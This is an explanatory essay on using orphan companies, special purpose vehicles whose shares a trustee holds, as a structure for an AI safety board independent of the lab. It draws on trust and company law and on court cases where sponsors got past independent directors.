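# Orphan companies as a model for an independent AI safety board

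## What is an orphan company, and why might an AI safety board need one?

An orphan company has no owner in the ordinary sense. A trustee holds its shares on trust, usually for a charity, so neither the business that had it set up nor the people who use it are shareholders. Banks and airlines use orphan companies to keep loans or aircraft separate from their own affairs. The same structure might help give an AI developer a safety board that the developer does not control.

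AI developers ("labs") mostly create their own overseers. A lab that creates a safety board usually owns it, appoints and removes its members, funds it, and decides what information it sees. The lab can use these four channels of control to steer the board without openly overruling it.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes two corporate boards whose short histories illustrate all four. Ownership, taken broadly, includes the power to decide whether the board exists. Google shut its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its appointees. At Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, the directors chose the ethics board's first members. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended, modest fees that it could also stop paying. Axon's control over information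 did the most damage. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

### Companies, trusts and orphans

A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist when its shares change hands. Its shareholders ordinarily choose the directors, who run the company or supervise its managers.

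Under the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006*, directors owe their general duties to the company, not to the shareholder who appointed them. They must follow the company's constitution, exercise independent judgment, avoid conflicts of interest and refuse benefits that third parties offer them because of their position. Their central duty is to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders, as a whole. But under section 172(2), if a company has purposes other than benefiting its members, the directors must work to achieve those purposes instead. The directors of a UK company formed to oversee AI safety would therefore have to pursue that purpose, whoever held the shares.

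The duty of independent judgment has a limit, however. A director does not breach it by following an agreement that the company has properly entered into, even one that restricts what the directors may decide later. A lab could therefore narrow its overseer's freedom quite lawfully, by writing the restrictions into the contract between them. (The Act covers UK companies. A company registered in Delaware or the Cayman Islands would come under different rules.)

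A trust is a relationship and, unlike a company, has no legal personality of its own. A person called the settlor puts assets under the control of a trustee, who must manage them for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. The *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (HCCH, 2026), a guide to the Hague Conference on Private International Law's convention on trusts, traces trusts to England around the twelfth century, when knights fighting abroad needed someone to look after their property. Under the convention, trust assets form a separate fund outside the trustee's own estate, and the trustee is accountable for managing them according to the trust's terms. In common-law countries, the trustee is usually described as the legal owner and the beneficiary as the equitable owner. A trustee can therefore be a company's registered shareholder without having any right to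 treat the shares as its own.

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company created for one transaction or task and not free to do anything else. Its sponsor is the business that has it set up and benefits from it. Typical sponsors are banks, finance companies and insurers, according to the *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009) by the Joint Forum, an international group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors. A bank might sell a pool of mortgages to an SPV, which borrows from investors to pay for them and repays the investors as the homeowners pay their mortgages. The investors want those mortgages to stay out of reach of the bank's creditors if the bank fails, so the SPV has to be separate from the bank in fact as well as on paper.

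Many SPVs, however, belong to their sponsors. Mourant's *Aircraft financing*, an offshore law firm's guide for airlines and their lenders, compares the two arrangements. In the simpler one, the airline owns the SPV that owns the aircraft, typically supplies the SPV's directors, and counts it as part of the corporate group. In the orphan arrangement, the airline still has the SPV set up, but a trust company holds the shares and an outside administrator usually provides the directors. A charity stands to receive whatever is left after the SPV has paid its debts.

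An orphan company is a company whose shares a trustee holds on trust, so that neither its founder nor its users own it. The share capital is normally a token amount, and the trust's beneficiary is normally a charity. In finance, the purpose is to separate the company from its sponsor, and any benefit to the charity is incidental.

According to the Joint Forum, placing the shares in a charitable trust ensures that the originator (the firm whose assets go into the vehicle, often the sponsor itself) does not own the vehicle, which helps in "making the case" that the originator does not control it. Ownership is evidence of control but not proof. Mourant warns the parties to a deal against seeking excessive control of an orphan SPV, since doing so could undermine the trust or expose them to treatment as shadow directors, people whom the law regards as directing a company without holding the title.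 The Joint Forum found orphan vehicles to be the most common type in the UK, Ireland and the Netherlands, whereas American sponsors typically own their vehicles and achieve the separation by other means. An American lab that adopted the form would therefore be using a structure found mainly in Europe and offshore.

### Where a safety board can sit

People use "safety board" for bodies with very different legal positions. One is a board committee, a group of the lab's own directors to whom the full board has delegated safety questions. OpenAI's safety committee began in this form. Such a committee can have real authority because it shares in the directors' power over management, but its members are still directors of the lab and owe their duties to it.

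An advisory panel is a group of outsiders whom the lab consults. For example, OpenAI announced its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* in October 2025, saying that members would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Within hours, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an erotic mode. The advisers unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026, but The Decoder reported that it cited a wish to focus on other products first, internal concerns and technical challenges, and maintained that the feature was still coming. The advice may have influenced that decision, but people outside the company cannot tell, and nothing in the council's stated role obliged OpenAI to follow it.

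The remaining possibility is an external body with its own legal personality. It can hold money, employ people, sign a contract with the lab, and sue if the lab breaks it. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram and operates through a trust and a company. An orphan company would also be a body of this kind.

### Five design questions from 2023

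In April 2023, Schuett and colleagues found little research on how an AI company should design an ethics board, which they defined as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They asked what responsibilities and legal structure the board should have, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions, whether those decisions should be binding, and what resources it needs. They listed options and argued from a handful of cases, without testing any of the options, but their questions are still a sensible place to begin.

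Schuett and colleagues compared two legal structures, internal and external boards. An internal board gets information more easily and understands how the company works, but management can disband it at will, and members who give unwelcome advice have less protection. An external board would be more independent and so a more credible commitment, and it could build expertise by serving several companies. However, it might wait longer for information and find the company's culture harder to understand. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept an external board because it would reduce the company's own independence.

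They suggested that an external board could be a nonprofit or a for-profit company, perhaps backed by a trust, as Meta's Oversight Board is. If the board is a company with shares, somebody has to hold them. If the lab held them, the board would be its subsidiary, and the lab could replace the directors whenever it wanted. An orphan company might avoid this problem.

According to Schuett and colleagues, a lab and an external board can agree by contract that the board's decisions bind the lab, with penalties for ignoring them, but the board cannot force the lab to comply. They can also agree on when the lab may override a decision, for example by requiring its directors to reach the same voting majority as the board did. The worst legal consequence the paper identifies is contractual liability, which in practice means paying for the breach. A rich lab in a hurry to release a model might be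 willing to pay. The other pressures the paper lists are informal: the board can publish its decision, board members can resign, employees can threaten to leave and shareholders can agitate. At the time of writing, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's.

Their category of resources covers money, information and outside expertise. Existing boards' needs ranged from almost no funding to tens of millions of dollars, and the authors thought only the company itself or philanthropists were plausible funders. A company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage, so they preferred indirect funding, such as a trust that the company funds several years in advance. They were at least as concerned about information. An external board relies on public sources and whatever the company chooses to share, and the company might withhold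 material, delay it or bury the important part in a long document. They advised boards to cross-check several sources, and considered internal auditors and outside assurance firms the most objective.

On appointments, they say that a board is more independent if it chooses its own future members, and that no one should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision.

### An orphan safety company

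In outline, a lab would act as sponsor and have a new company, here called an orphan safety company, set up solely to oversee the safety of the lab's models. A licensed trust company, the share trustee, would hold all the shares on trust for a charity or a stated purpose. The safety board would be either the new company's board of directors or a panel of experts that the company engages. A contract would oblige the lab to pay for the work and supply information, but the lab would own no shares and have no claim on any surplus. No published proposal seems to apply the orphan form by name to an AI safety board, so the case for one has to draw on finance, trust and company law, and neighbouring experiments such as Meta's Oversight Board and the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

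Putting the shares on trust closes the ownership channel but leaves the other three open unless further documents close them. Even without owning shares, the lab could reserve a right to nominate the directors, renegotiate the fee every year after seeing that year's decisions, or hand over test results late and incomplete.

### Independence and power

A lab that announced an orphan safety company would probably make two easily confused claims about it. The first is that the company is independent, meaning the lab cannot steer it through any of the four channels. The second is that the company has power over the lab, meaning it can make the lab do something the lab would rather not do, such as delay a release.

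Independence from a lab and power over it can exist separately. A university researcher who tests a lab's public models on a government grant may be independent of the lab but have no power over it. The lab's chief executive has the power to halt a release, but isn't an independent overseer. OpenAI's well-being council had little power because its role was purely advisory, and little independence because OpenAI selected its members.

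Having a trustee own a company's shares can help make the company independent, but it doesn't give the company power over anyone else. In finance, independence is often enough, because an SPV already owns the mortgages or aircraft and has little need to control its sponsor. An orphan safety company would own nothing the lab depends on, so any power over the lab would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a contract, a special share in the lab that carries a veto, or legislation.

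The more a safety company can compel a lab to do, the more the lab has to lose by giving up control of the company's appointments and funding. Schuett and colleagues predicted much the same resistance. A lab may find it easy to grant full independence to a body that can only write reports. Those reports could still be useful, because the lab would have no chance to soften them. If the body had seen the relevant facts, its reports would give regulators, insurers and investors better evidence than the lab's own account, though at least one of them would have to be prepared to act on it.

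## How does an orphan company keep its sponsor from controlling it?

Once a trustee holds the shares, contracts provide the rest of an orphan company's separation from its sponsor. The sponsor, the trustee, the lenders and the firm supplying the directors sign these contracts before the company does any business. The contracts settle nearly everything, including what the company may do, whom it pays and who must agree before it can file for bankruptcy, so few decisions remain for the sponsor to control.

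### Why a sponsor gives up ownership

A sponsor usually has two reasons for using an orphan. One is bankruptcy remoteness, which means the company is unlikely to enter insolvency proceedings, whether because of its own debts or because its sponsor has failed. Noteholders, the investors who lend to the SPV, can then judge the loans or aircraft it owns without also investigating the sponsor's finances. According to Finnigan and Ward, who describe Cayman Islands practice for the offshore law firm Conyers, this makes the notes easier to sell and lets the SPV borrow more cheaply.

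The other reason is accounting. According to Mourant's *Repackaging Transactions*, a guide for banks that arrange such deals, the arranging bank wants the SPV to count as an independent company, not its subsidiary. A bank that sells loans to an orphan SPV may then be able to take them off its balance sheet. If it does, it no longer has to hold capital against them. Giving up the shares does not guarantee this result, because the accounting treatment also depends on who controls the SPV and who bears its gains and losses.

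A sponsor that interfered with the orphan company could lose the accounting treatment and alarm the investors whose money it wants. A lab would have no comparable financial reason to leave a safety company alone.

### Setting up the company

Forming a Cayman company can take as little as 24 to 48 hours, according to Finnigan and Ward. Sponsors use a new company for each deal, so it has no old debts or lawsuits. By custom, its share capital is 250 shares of $1 each, all issued at the start. Nobody can dilute the trustee's holding by buying new shares, because the company has no more to issue.

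The shares go to a share trustee, a trust company licensed by the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority. The trustee records the arrangement in a declaration of trust. If the trustee becomes insolvent, its creditors cannot take the shares. A court may appoint a new trustee, which must follow the same declaration.

In the declaration, the trustee also gives up most of a shareholder's usual powers. Until the SPV has met all its obligations under the deal, the trustee must keep the shares and cannot change the company's constitution or wind the company up. It also cannot change the terms of the trust without the consent of whichever party the declaration nominates to instruct it. If that party were the sponsor, the sponsor would have a say over the trust itself. A trustee that broke these promises might have to pay damages and could lose its licence.

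The charity has no say in the company and no claim on the shares themselves. It may eventually receive only a surplus made up of the $250 of capital and a transaction fee of about the same size. In an aircraft deal that Mourant diagrams, the lenders are the trust's beneficiaries while their loan is outstanding, and the charity replaces them only afterwards. The small sum still serves a legal purpose, because Mourant warns that the arrangement might look like a sham without some benefit to the trust.

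Cayman law requires only one director, though two are customary. The SPV cannot have employees under the terms of the deal, so it signs an administration agreement with a corporate services firm. The firm supplies professional directors and officers, keeps the records and makes sure the SPV meets its legal and contractual obligations. The directors must use their powers to pursue the objects in the SPV's constitution.

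According to Mourant, the firm that provides the directors is often the share trustee as well. In Mourant's own diagram, Mourant Trustees holds the shares and Mourant Directors supplies the board. Although the firm is separate from the sponsor, the sponsor will normally have had a say in choosing it, and a shareholder is unlikely to watch the directors closely when both belong to the same firm.

### Keeping the company to its task

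Each standard restriction addresses a particular way the separation could fail. The simplest failure is that the company takes on other business and acquires debts or lawsuits unrelated to the deal. Its constitution therefore limits its purposes to the transaction. The company also promises in the deal contracts to do nothing else, and the administrator promises not to act inconsistently with those limits.

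In the Cayman Islands, the contractual promise gives investors more protection than the constitution does. *Structured Finance Criteria Introduced for Cayman Islands Special-Purpose Entities* (Vernier, Dawson and Bell, 2002), which sets out the tests that the rating agency Standard & Poor's applied to Cayman companies, explains why. If the directors go beyond the company's objects, their action is still legally effective. Only shareholders or directors can go to court beforehand to stop it, and afterwards only the company can sue the directors for any loss.

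The noteholders have contractual rights of their own. If the SPV breaks its promise, it is in default, and the noteholders can enforce their claims over its assets or ask a court for an injunction. A safety company might likewise need to give an outsider a contractual right to enforce the purpose stated in its constitution.

A court may also treat the SPV and its sponsor as a single business. If a controlling company has ignored the boundary between itself and the SPV, courts in some countries can consolidate the two, pooling their assets and using the SPV's loans to pay the controlling company's creditors. Under separateness covenants, the SPV promises to maintain this boundary by keeping its own books and bank accounts, acting in its own name, dealing with the sponsor on ordinary commercial terms, using its own stationery and correcting anyone who mistakes it for part of the sponsor. Mourant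 adds that the SPV should have its own lawyers, and that its directors should consider each transaction and pass a resolution on it.

These seemingly minor formalities can matter more than the design of the board, according to the notes to the ABA Business Law Section's *Model Form of Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), a template for Delaware SPVs from a committee of the American Bar Association. The drafters expect an American court considering consolidation to care more about whether the company mixed its money with the sponsor's and kept proper records than about its management structure.

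### Keeping creditors in line

An SPV could also fail because its assets are worth less than its debts. To prevent this, each creditor agrees to a limited recourse clause, under which it can be paid only from specified assets and any debt left when those run out is cancelled. The creditor bears the loss, and the shortfall can't make the company insolvent.

Under a non-petition clause, each creditor promises not to ask a court to wind the company up, usually until a year and a day after the deal ends. Without this promise, one creditor could force an early liquidation and disrupt payments to the other creditors. Section 95(2) of the Cayman Islands Companies Act requires the court to dismiss or adjourn a petition from anyone who has made such a promise.

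The clause binds only those who sign it, which is another reason to stop the SPV from dealing with outsiders. The SPV also agrees not to borrow more unless the new debt leaves the existing noteholders no worse off. The noteholders take security over nearly all the SPV's assets, so other creditors would gain little by forcing a liquidation.

The contracts also fix the order of payments, known as the waterfall, so the directors have no discretion to favour the sponsor. The SPV typically pays its trustees and administrator first, then the senior noteholders, and finally any lenders who have agreed to wait. It must pay each group everything it is due before paying the next.

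The sponsor cannot punish the directors by cutting their budget, because their fees come from the income on assets that the SPV already owns. Mourant makes the same point about appointments, saying that an independent director should receive no payment from the arranging bank. These deals block control through money more thoroughly than control through the other three channels. A safety company would need a comparable income of its own to get the same protection.

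### The independent director

A sponsor in financial trouble might want its SPV to file for bankruptcy too, even if the SPV can pay its debts. The sponsor could then try to draw the SPV's assets into its own proceedings. S&P Global Ratings' *Structured Finance* (2017), the rating agency's criteria for deals outside the United States, gives this risk as the reason for having an independent director. A sponsor that controls the whole board could easily arrange such a filing, but would find it harder if the filing needed the vote of a director with no ties to the sponsor.

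Lawyers require a vote before the company can file for bankruptcy because American courts tend to treat an outright ban on filing as void. *Bankruptcy Remoteness*, a white paper by the task force that also wrote the Delaware template, reports that courts have upheld the voting requirement.

The ABA Business Law Section defines an "independent manager", the equivalent of an independent director in a Delaware limited liability company. It must be a person who has none of the following ties to the SPV or its corporate group, and who has had none in the five years before appointment:

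- a position as an employee, director, officer, partner, member or shareholder
- a business relationship as a customer or supplier
- an immediate family member with either kind of tie.

The five-year look-back stops a sponsor from filling the seat with someone who has just left its staff. There is an exception for people whom a corporate services firm supplies as part of its normal business, since the firm would otherwise count as a supplier.

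Real agreements follow the same pattern. In January 2026, the Japanese financial group Nomura adopted an agreement for a Delaware company that handles mortgage-backed securities (Nomura, 2026). It uses the same five-year period but also excludes the sponsor's lawyers and, with narrow exceptions, anyone who earns any revenue from dealing with the sponsor. However, serving as an independent director of the sponsor's other SPVs doesn't disqualify anyone, so one person could sit on the boards of a dozen Nomura SPVs and count as independent on each.

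Professional directors hold many seats. CSC, an American corporate services firm, advertises that it has more than 5,000 such appointments on file. The standard definition of an independent director excludes people with jobs, contracts or relatives at the sponsor. It does not exclude people who hope the sponsor will choose them again, though that hope may well be a professional director's strongest tie to the sponsor.

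In the ABA Business Law Section's template, an SPV has at least two independent managers, and all of them must consent before it can file for bankruptcy, merge, dissolve or sell substantially all its assets. When they vote on these matters, they must consider only the interests of the SPV and its creditors, not the sponsor's wider interests.

The sponsor can remove an independent manager only for cause, such as bad faith, gross negligence, a criminal charge or a large increase in fees, and the removal takes effect only when a successor has accepted the post. The drafters advise that a considered refusal to approve a bankruptcy should never count as cause. Schuett and colleagues wanted similar protection for members of an AI ethics board.

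The protection is limited, however. The sponsor still appoints the independent managers and their successors. The managers have little authority beyond the listed decisions, and the sponsor may inspect all the company's books and records. A safety board on these terms would have secure seats, but the lab would choose its members and could read its files.

Both of these agreements are for companies that the sponsor owns. For a Cayman orphan, Standard & Poor's did not require an independent director. Vernier and colleagues explained that, under Cayman law as it stood in 2002, directors normally had no power to put a company into voluntary liquidation. The shareholders had that power, so the agency instead required the share trustee to agree not to vote for liquidation until at least six months, or another period set by insolvency law, after the SPV had repaid its notes. The trustee could vote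 for liquidation earlier only if this was in the noteholders' best interests or their representative told it to. In 2017, S&P Global Ratings was still applying these criteria to Cayman companies.

The agency had worked out who could make the dangerous decision and restricted that person. Anyone designing a safety company could use the same method, starting by listing the decisions a lab would most like to influence.

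### Who checks the terms

The noteholders have the strongest reason to check that the SPV stays separate from its sponsor, because they lose money if it doesn't. They are often numerous and scattered, so a note trustee acts for them and holds their security over the SPV's assets. The note trustee is a different body from the share trustee, which holds the SPV's shares.

Lenders can also have rights over the shares. In aircraft deals, according to Mourant, the share trustee usually mortgages the shares to the lender. If the company defaults, the lender can take control of it and sell either the company or the aircraft. An orphan company is therefore independent of its sponsor but not of its lenders.

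Rating agencies check the documents against published criteria and keep a role after the deal closes. Under the agreement at Nomura, for example, the sponsor cannot change the most important clauses while rated debt is outstanding unless each agency confirms in writing that the change will not harm its rating. But a good rating does not rule out insolvency. S&P Global Ratings stresses that "insolvency-remote" is not a legal term and does not mean insolvency-proof. The agency weighs all the features of a deal together rather than relying on any single one.

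Law firms give formal opinions on whether the loans have really left the sponsor's estate (a true sale opinion) and whether a court would pool the SPV's assets with another company's (a non-consolidation opinion). Finnigan and Ward describe both as usual for orphan deals, although Vernier and colleagues wrote that Standard & Poor's would not normally ask for a non-consolidation opinion when a trust held the shares. Both opinions rest on factual assumptions, and a court may disagree with them.

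All these checks exist to protect the noteholders. The people who carry them out have little reason to object if the sponsor profits greatly from the deal, as long as the noteholders are paid first.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A bank sells $500 million of loans to an orphan SPV that it has had set up. The SPV raises $450 million of the price by issuing senior notes that pay 5% interest. It borrows the other $50 million from the bank through a subordinated loan, which ranks behind the notes. The loans yield 7%, so the SPV receives $35 million a year and pays it out in this order:

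| Order | Payment | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fees to trustees, administrator and other service providers | $500,000 |
| 2 | Interest to the senior noteholders | $22,500,000 |
| 3 | Profit that the SPV keeps | $1,000 |
| 4 | Return to the bank on its subordinated loan | $11,999,000 |

The bank earns about 24% a year on its $50 million, while the noteholders earn 5% on their $450 million. After five years, the bank has received almost $60 million and the SPV has kept $5,000 in profit. With the $250 of share capital, the charity can expect at most $5,250, before any costs of winding up.

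The bank earns a high return partly because it bears the first losses. If the yield on the loans fell to 5%, the SPV would receive only $25 million a year. The noteholders would still receive their full $22.5 million, but the bank's share would drop to just under $2 million. If borrowers instead failed to repay $60 million of the original $500 million, the bank would lose its entire $50 million and the noteholders would lose the remaining $10 million. Under the limited recourse clauses, neither could demand the shortfall from the SPV.

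The bank owns no shares in the SPV and has no vote on its board, but it still receives nearly everything left after the fees and the noteholders' interest, much as a shareholder would through dividends. It does not need to control the directors, because the contracts already require them to make these payments. Similarly, a lab could give up all its shares in a safety company and still secure much of what it wanted by settling the contract terms before the board first met.

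## Has that independence held when the sponsor wanted something else?

Sponsors have bypassed the protections several times, usually by using a right that the contracts left them. But few of these disputes involve true orphans. The two leading American cases on independent directors, Kingston Square and General Growth Properties, concern vehicles that the sponsor owned or controlled. The fullest statistical study covers ordinary companies in bankruptcy, and the main Cayman Islands case on passive directors involved a hedge fund. True orphans were involved in two controversies, one British and one Irish, over the charities behind them. The shortage of litigation about orphans may mean that the structure works, or only that their contracts leave the directors little to decide.

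### Getting past an independent director

Morton Ginsberg controlled 38 entities that owned apartment complexes in Florida, New York and elsewhere. The entities borrowed about $277 million in two deals, in 1991 and 1993. The lenders insisted on a clause that stopped each borrower from filing for bankruptcy unless every director, including an independent one, agreed.

Judge Tina Brozman (1997) recounted in *In re Kingston Square Associates* that the independent director, Laurence Richardson, had been a vice president at Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ), the investment bank behind the loans, and then its paid consultant on the first deal. He received $25,000 a year for sitting on the borrowers' boards and another $30,000 for three other boards he had joined at DLJ's request. When his fees were overdue, he called DLJ to ask who would pay them. He was independent of Ginsberg but hardly of the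 lenders, and Brozman described the director in such deals as "the mortgagee's designee".

The borrowers defaulted, and in 1994 the lenders began foreclosing. Ginsberg believed the properties were worth more than the debt, but he could not have the borrowers file for bankruptcy without Richardson's vote. American law also lets creditors put a company into bankruptcy without its consent. A company that Ginsberg controlled advanced $75,000 to a law firm, which looked for creditors willing to do this. Only one trade creditor of each borrower agreed. The other petitioners were the borrowers' own lawyers and consultants. The law firm's time records show 49 conversations or attempted conversations with Ginsberg and his agents, and 12 with the creditors it was supposed to represent.

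Brozman found that the borrowers had plainly orchestrated the filings, but she refused to dismiss the cases on that ground alone. The borrowers had some reason to think a reorganisation could succeed, and they had not evaded any statute or court order. The veto had worked as the documents specified, but the sponsor had reached the same result by another route. A non-petition clause would have blocked that route only for creditors who had signed one.

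The boards had barely functioned. After the two deals closed, the directors did not meet until December 1996. By then the companies had defaulted, receivers had taken over the properties and the lenders had won foreclosure judgments. The directors' only recorded business was approving a maintenance loan in 1993. Seeing strong signs that the boards had abandoned their duties, Brozman ordered the appointment of trustees to run the bankruptcies.

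The sponsor in the second case, General Growth Properties, acted more directly. It owned or managed more than 200 American shopping centres, most of them through separate subsidiaries that had each borrowed against a single property. The malls were making money, but the group had about $18 billion of debt falling due by the end of 2012 and could not refinance it after the credit market collapsed. In April 2009 the parent and 387 of its companies filed for bankruptcy. Lenders to about twenty of the subsidiaries asked the court to dismiss those cases, arguing that the subsidiaries could pay their own debts and had filed only to help the parent.

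Many of the subsidiaries needed the consent of two independent managers to file for bankruptcy. CSC, the corporate services firm, had supplied managers to the boards of more than 150 of them. Shortly before the filing, General Growth replaced these managers with two restructuring specialists, Charles Cremens and John Howard, who voted for bankruptcy. The CSC managers learned of their dismissal only afterwards, from a letter dated the day of the filing. It gave 4 March, six weeks earlier, as the date their service ended.

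Judge Allan Gropper (2009), in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc.*, called the dismissals of the subsidiaries' independent managers "admittedly surreptitious" but allowed the bankruptcies to continue. The subsidiaries' documents did not forbid replacing the managers, and the new ones met the definition of independence. The lenders conceded that General Growth had not breached the documents. General Growth said it had wanted people with restructuring experience and had kept quiet to avoid publicity about its plans.

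The judge's reasoning about loyalty was a bigger setback for the lenders. The agreements required independent managers to consider only the interests of the company, "including its respective creditors", to the extent the law allowed, and gave them the same duties as directors of a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, directors of a solvent company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and nobody argued that these companies were insolvent. The group was, directly or indirectly, the sole shareholder, so independent managers could take its needs into account. Gropper wrote that lenders were "mistaken" if they expected the managers to sit on a board solely to vote "no". The CSC managers may have understood their duty the same way, since on the boards where they still served, they too voted to file.

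Gropper insisted that nothing in the ruling allowed a court to pool one mall's assets and debts with those of the parent or another subsidiary. The lenders also kept their claims on the buildings. But they lost some protection in practice, because the court had already let the subsidiaries pass surplus cash up to the parent. In return, the lenders got safeguards such as continued interest payments and new security over the cash.

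Tighter drafting, such as the for-cause removal clause in the American Bar Association's template, could have prevented the swap of managers. It helps less with the duty to shareholders, because that duty arises from who owns the company. This favors the orphan form, since an orphan's shareholder is a trustee with no wider business to rescue.

### Directors who want to be chosen again

Even with a share trustee, professional directors still hope to be chosen again. The best evidence on whether this hope affects their decisions comes from American companies in Chapter 11, the bankruptcy procedure for reorganising a business.

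In *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors*, Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel (2022) studied specialists who join a company's board around the time it files for bankruptcy and whom the company presents to the court as independent. Private-equity funds often control these companies, and creditors may accuse a fund of stripping money out of the company before it collapsed. The new directors frequently take charge of that claim and decide whether the company should sue the people who had them appointed.

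The three law professors began with 770 companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2004 and 2019 with more than $250 million in assets or debts. For 454 of them, they could find both a list of directors and the disclosure statement that explains the bankruptcy plan to creditors. They searched the statements for mentions of independent or disinterested directors, read the matching passages, and found 78 companies with bankruptcy directors. The share of companies with such directors rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019. According to the disclosure statements, the directors had investigated claims against insiders in 46% of the 78 cases.

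Unsecured creditors, who have no collateral and usually stand to lose most, recovered an average of 28% of what they were owed in cases with bankruptcy directors and 37% in the rest. That difference was not statistically significant until a regression controlled for factors such as the company's debt relative to its assets, the share of its debt that was secured, and private-equity ownership. With the full set of controls, bankruptcy directors were associated with recoveries about 20% lower.

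Companies may appoint these directors when they expect an especially difficult bankruptcy, in which creditors would have done badly anyway. Quarrels among creditors or trouble with regulators could make a case harder without appearing in the financial data. Ellias and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but argue that their result at least shifts the burden of proof to those who say that bankruptcy directors improve matters. That is reasonable in a policy debate, though the estimate still can't show that the directors caused the losses.

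The evidence on repeat appointments is more direct. The study identifies 15 "super-repeaters" in its sample, who held an average of 17 directorships each. Two law firms represented 47% of the companies whose boards they sat on. Ellias and colleagues argue that such directors suffer from "auditioning bias" because their next job depends on private-equity funds and a few law firms, which gives them reason to please those funds and firms at the creditors' expense. They have this incentive even if no one gives them instructions or offers them a bribe.

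The 2017 bankruptcy of the shoe retailer Payless shows how this might work. Its private-equity owners had taken $350 million in dividends before it failed. Payless appointed Charles Cremens to its board at the suggestion of its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. He had worked on other Kirkland bankruptcies and had ties to one of the owners. He was apparently the same Charles Cremens who had joined the General Growth boards eight years earlier, when Kirkland was also among the debtors' lawyers.

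Cremens and his lawyers reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed 12 witnesses. But he did not hire an expert on the central question, whether Payless was already insolvent when it paid the dividends, and he opposed the creditors' attempt to hire their own financial adviser. His lawyers said that he saw himself as a mediator. With little time left before Payless was due to leave bankruptcy, the creditors settled for $21 million, or 6% of the $350 million in dividends. The owners had always said the claims were weak, and a court was unlikely to award the full amount. Still, the creditors could not tell whether the settlement was fair or favored the owners.

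*The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance in Chapter 11* (2026), a practitioners' article, reports the criticism of repeat players but also the argument that bankruptcy directors bring expertise that existing boards often lack. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About the Value of Bankruptcy Directors* describes a time when outside trustees with little knowledge of the industry ran bankruptcies and creditors recovered very little. It adds that creditors can already protect themselves by asking for an examiner or a trustee, or by seeking to bring the company's claims themselves. These defenses concern whether bankruptcy directors are useful, and they don't remove the directors' incentive to please whoever makes the next appointment.

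Courts have begun to take that incentive more seriously. *Questioning an Independent Director's Independence* (Rosen and Cargill, 2023) observes that judges once looked mainly at a director's links to the company, but increasingly examine links to whoever nominated the director. Ellias and colleagues go further and propose that courts treat a bankruptcy director as independent only if the appointment is supported by an overwhelming majority of the creditors whose money is at risk, who are the people the director is supposed to protect.

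### What the law asks of a passive director

Directors can also fail by doing nothing, as Ginsberg's boards did. The courts of the Cayman Islands, where many orphans are registered, set out what they expect of directors in a case about the Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund. The fund was not an orphan vehicle, although a trust company held its only voting shares. Magnus Peterson, who controlled its investment manager, filled the board with his brother Stefan and their stepfather, Hans Ekstrom, who was then about 79. Neither took a fee, and both met the Irish Stock Exchange's test of independence, which covered executive roles with the manager but not family ties.

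Peterson hid the fund's trading losses behind fictitious interest-rate contracts with another company in his group, which had almost no assets. On paper these contracts were worth more than $600 million by the end of 2008. The fund's rules limited its exposure to any one trading partner to 20% of its assets. After mid-2006 the contracts generally made up more than 70% of its reported net value, but the directors noticed nothing. When the financial crisis came, the fund paid departing investors far more than their shares were worth, and then collapsed.

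Justice Andrew Jones (2011), in *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom*, accepted that directors may delegate investment, administration and accounting to professional firms, but held that they must still supervise those firms and not wait for someone to report a problem. Before a fund opens, its directors should read the service contracts and make sure that every necessary task is assigned to one of the firms. They can't leave this to lawyers who act for the promoter. After that, they should review the fund's latest accounts every quarter and question the administrator. They must not behave as "automatons" who sign whatever the manager puts in front of them. The same standard applies to directors who serve without pay.

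Peterson's relatives held regular board meetings and kept minutes, but in almost six years they never asked the administrator to attend. Jones concluded that they had knowingly neglected their duties and ordered each of them to pay $111 million.

The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal reversed that order. Sir John Chadwick (2015), in the appeal judgment of the same name, agreed that both men had been careless. The administrator's report for the third quarter of 2008 named the trading partner in a four-line section directly above the one the directors relied on for warnings. Stefan Peterson had not read that section, and Ekstrom had not read the page.

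But the fund's articles of association, like those of many companies, excused directors from liability for anything short of "wilful neglect or default". Jones had reasoned that directors who knew they had a duty to supervise and made no serious attempt to do so must have neglected it on purpose. Chadwick found the evidence just as consistent with gross negligence or an honest misunderstanding of the job. The court held that neglect is wilful only if a director at least suspects that he may be breaching his duty and decides to carry on anyway.

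The court adopted this rule even though the fund's lawyers had pointed out that a director who wonders whether he is doing enough, and then does no more, may be liable, while one who never considers the question is safe. Together, the two judgments leave professional directors with a demanding duty but, where the articles contain such a clause, little financial reason to fear breaching it. In practice, the sponsor's lawyers usually draft the articles, so they decide whether directors get this protection.

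### The charity behind the shares

Northern Rock, the British bank that suffered a run in September 2007, had financed much of its mortgage lending through a group of vehicles called Granite. These were true orphans, with a professional trustee holding the shares of the top company and a small local charity, Down's Syndrome North East, named as the beneficiary. When the bank's troubles drew attention to Granite, it emerged that the charity had not known of its role and had received no money from Granite.

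None of this made Granite legally defective, since its separation from Northern Rock did not depend on the charity taking an interest. But a charity that doesn't know it is a beneficiary cannot notice or complain when something goes wrong. Naming a charity as beneficiary suggested public benefit and outside oversight, but the charity provided neither.

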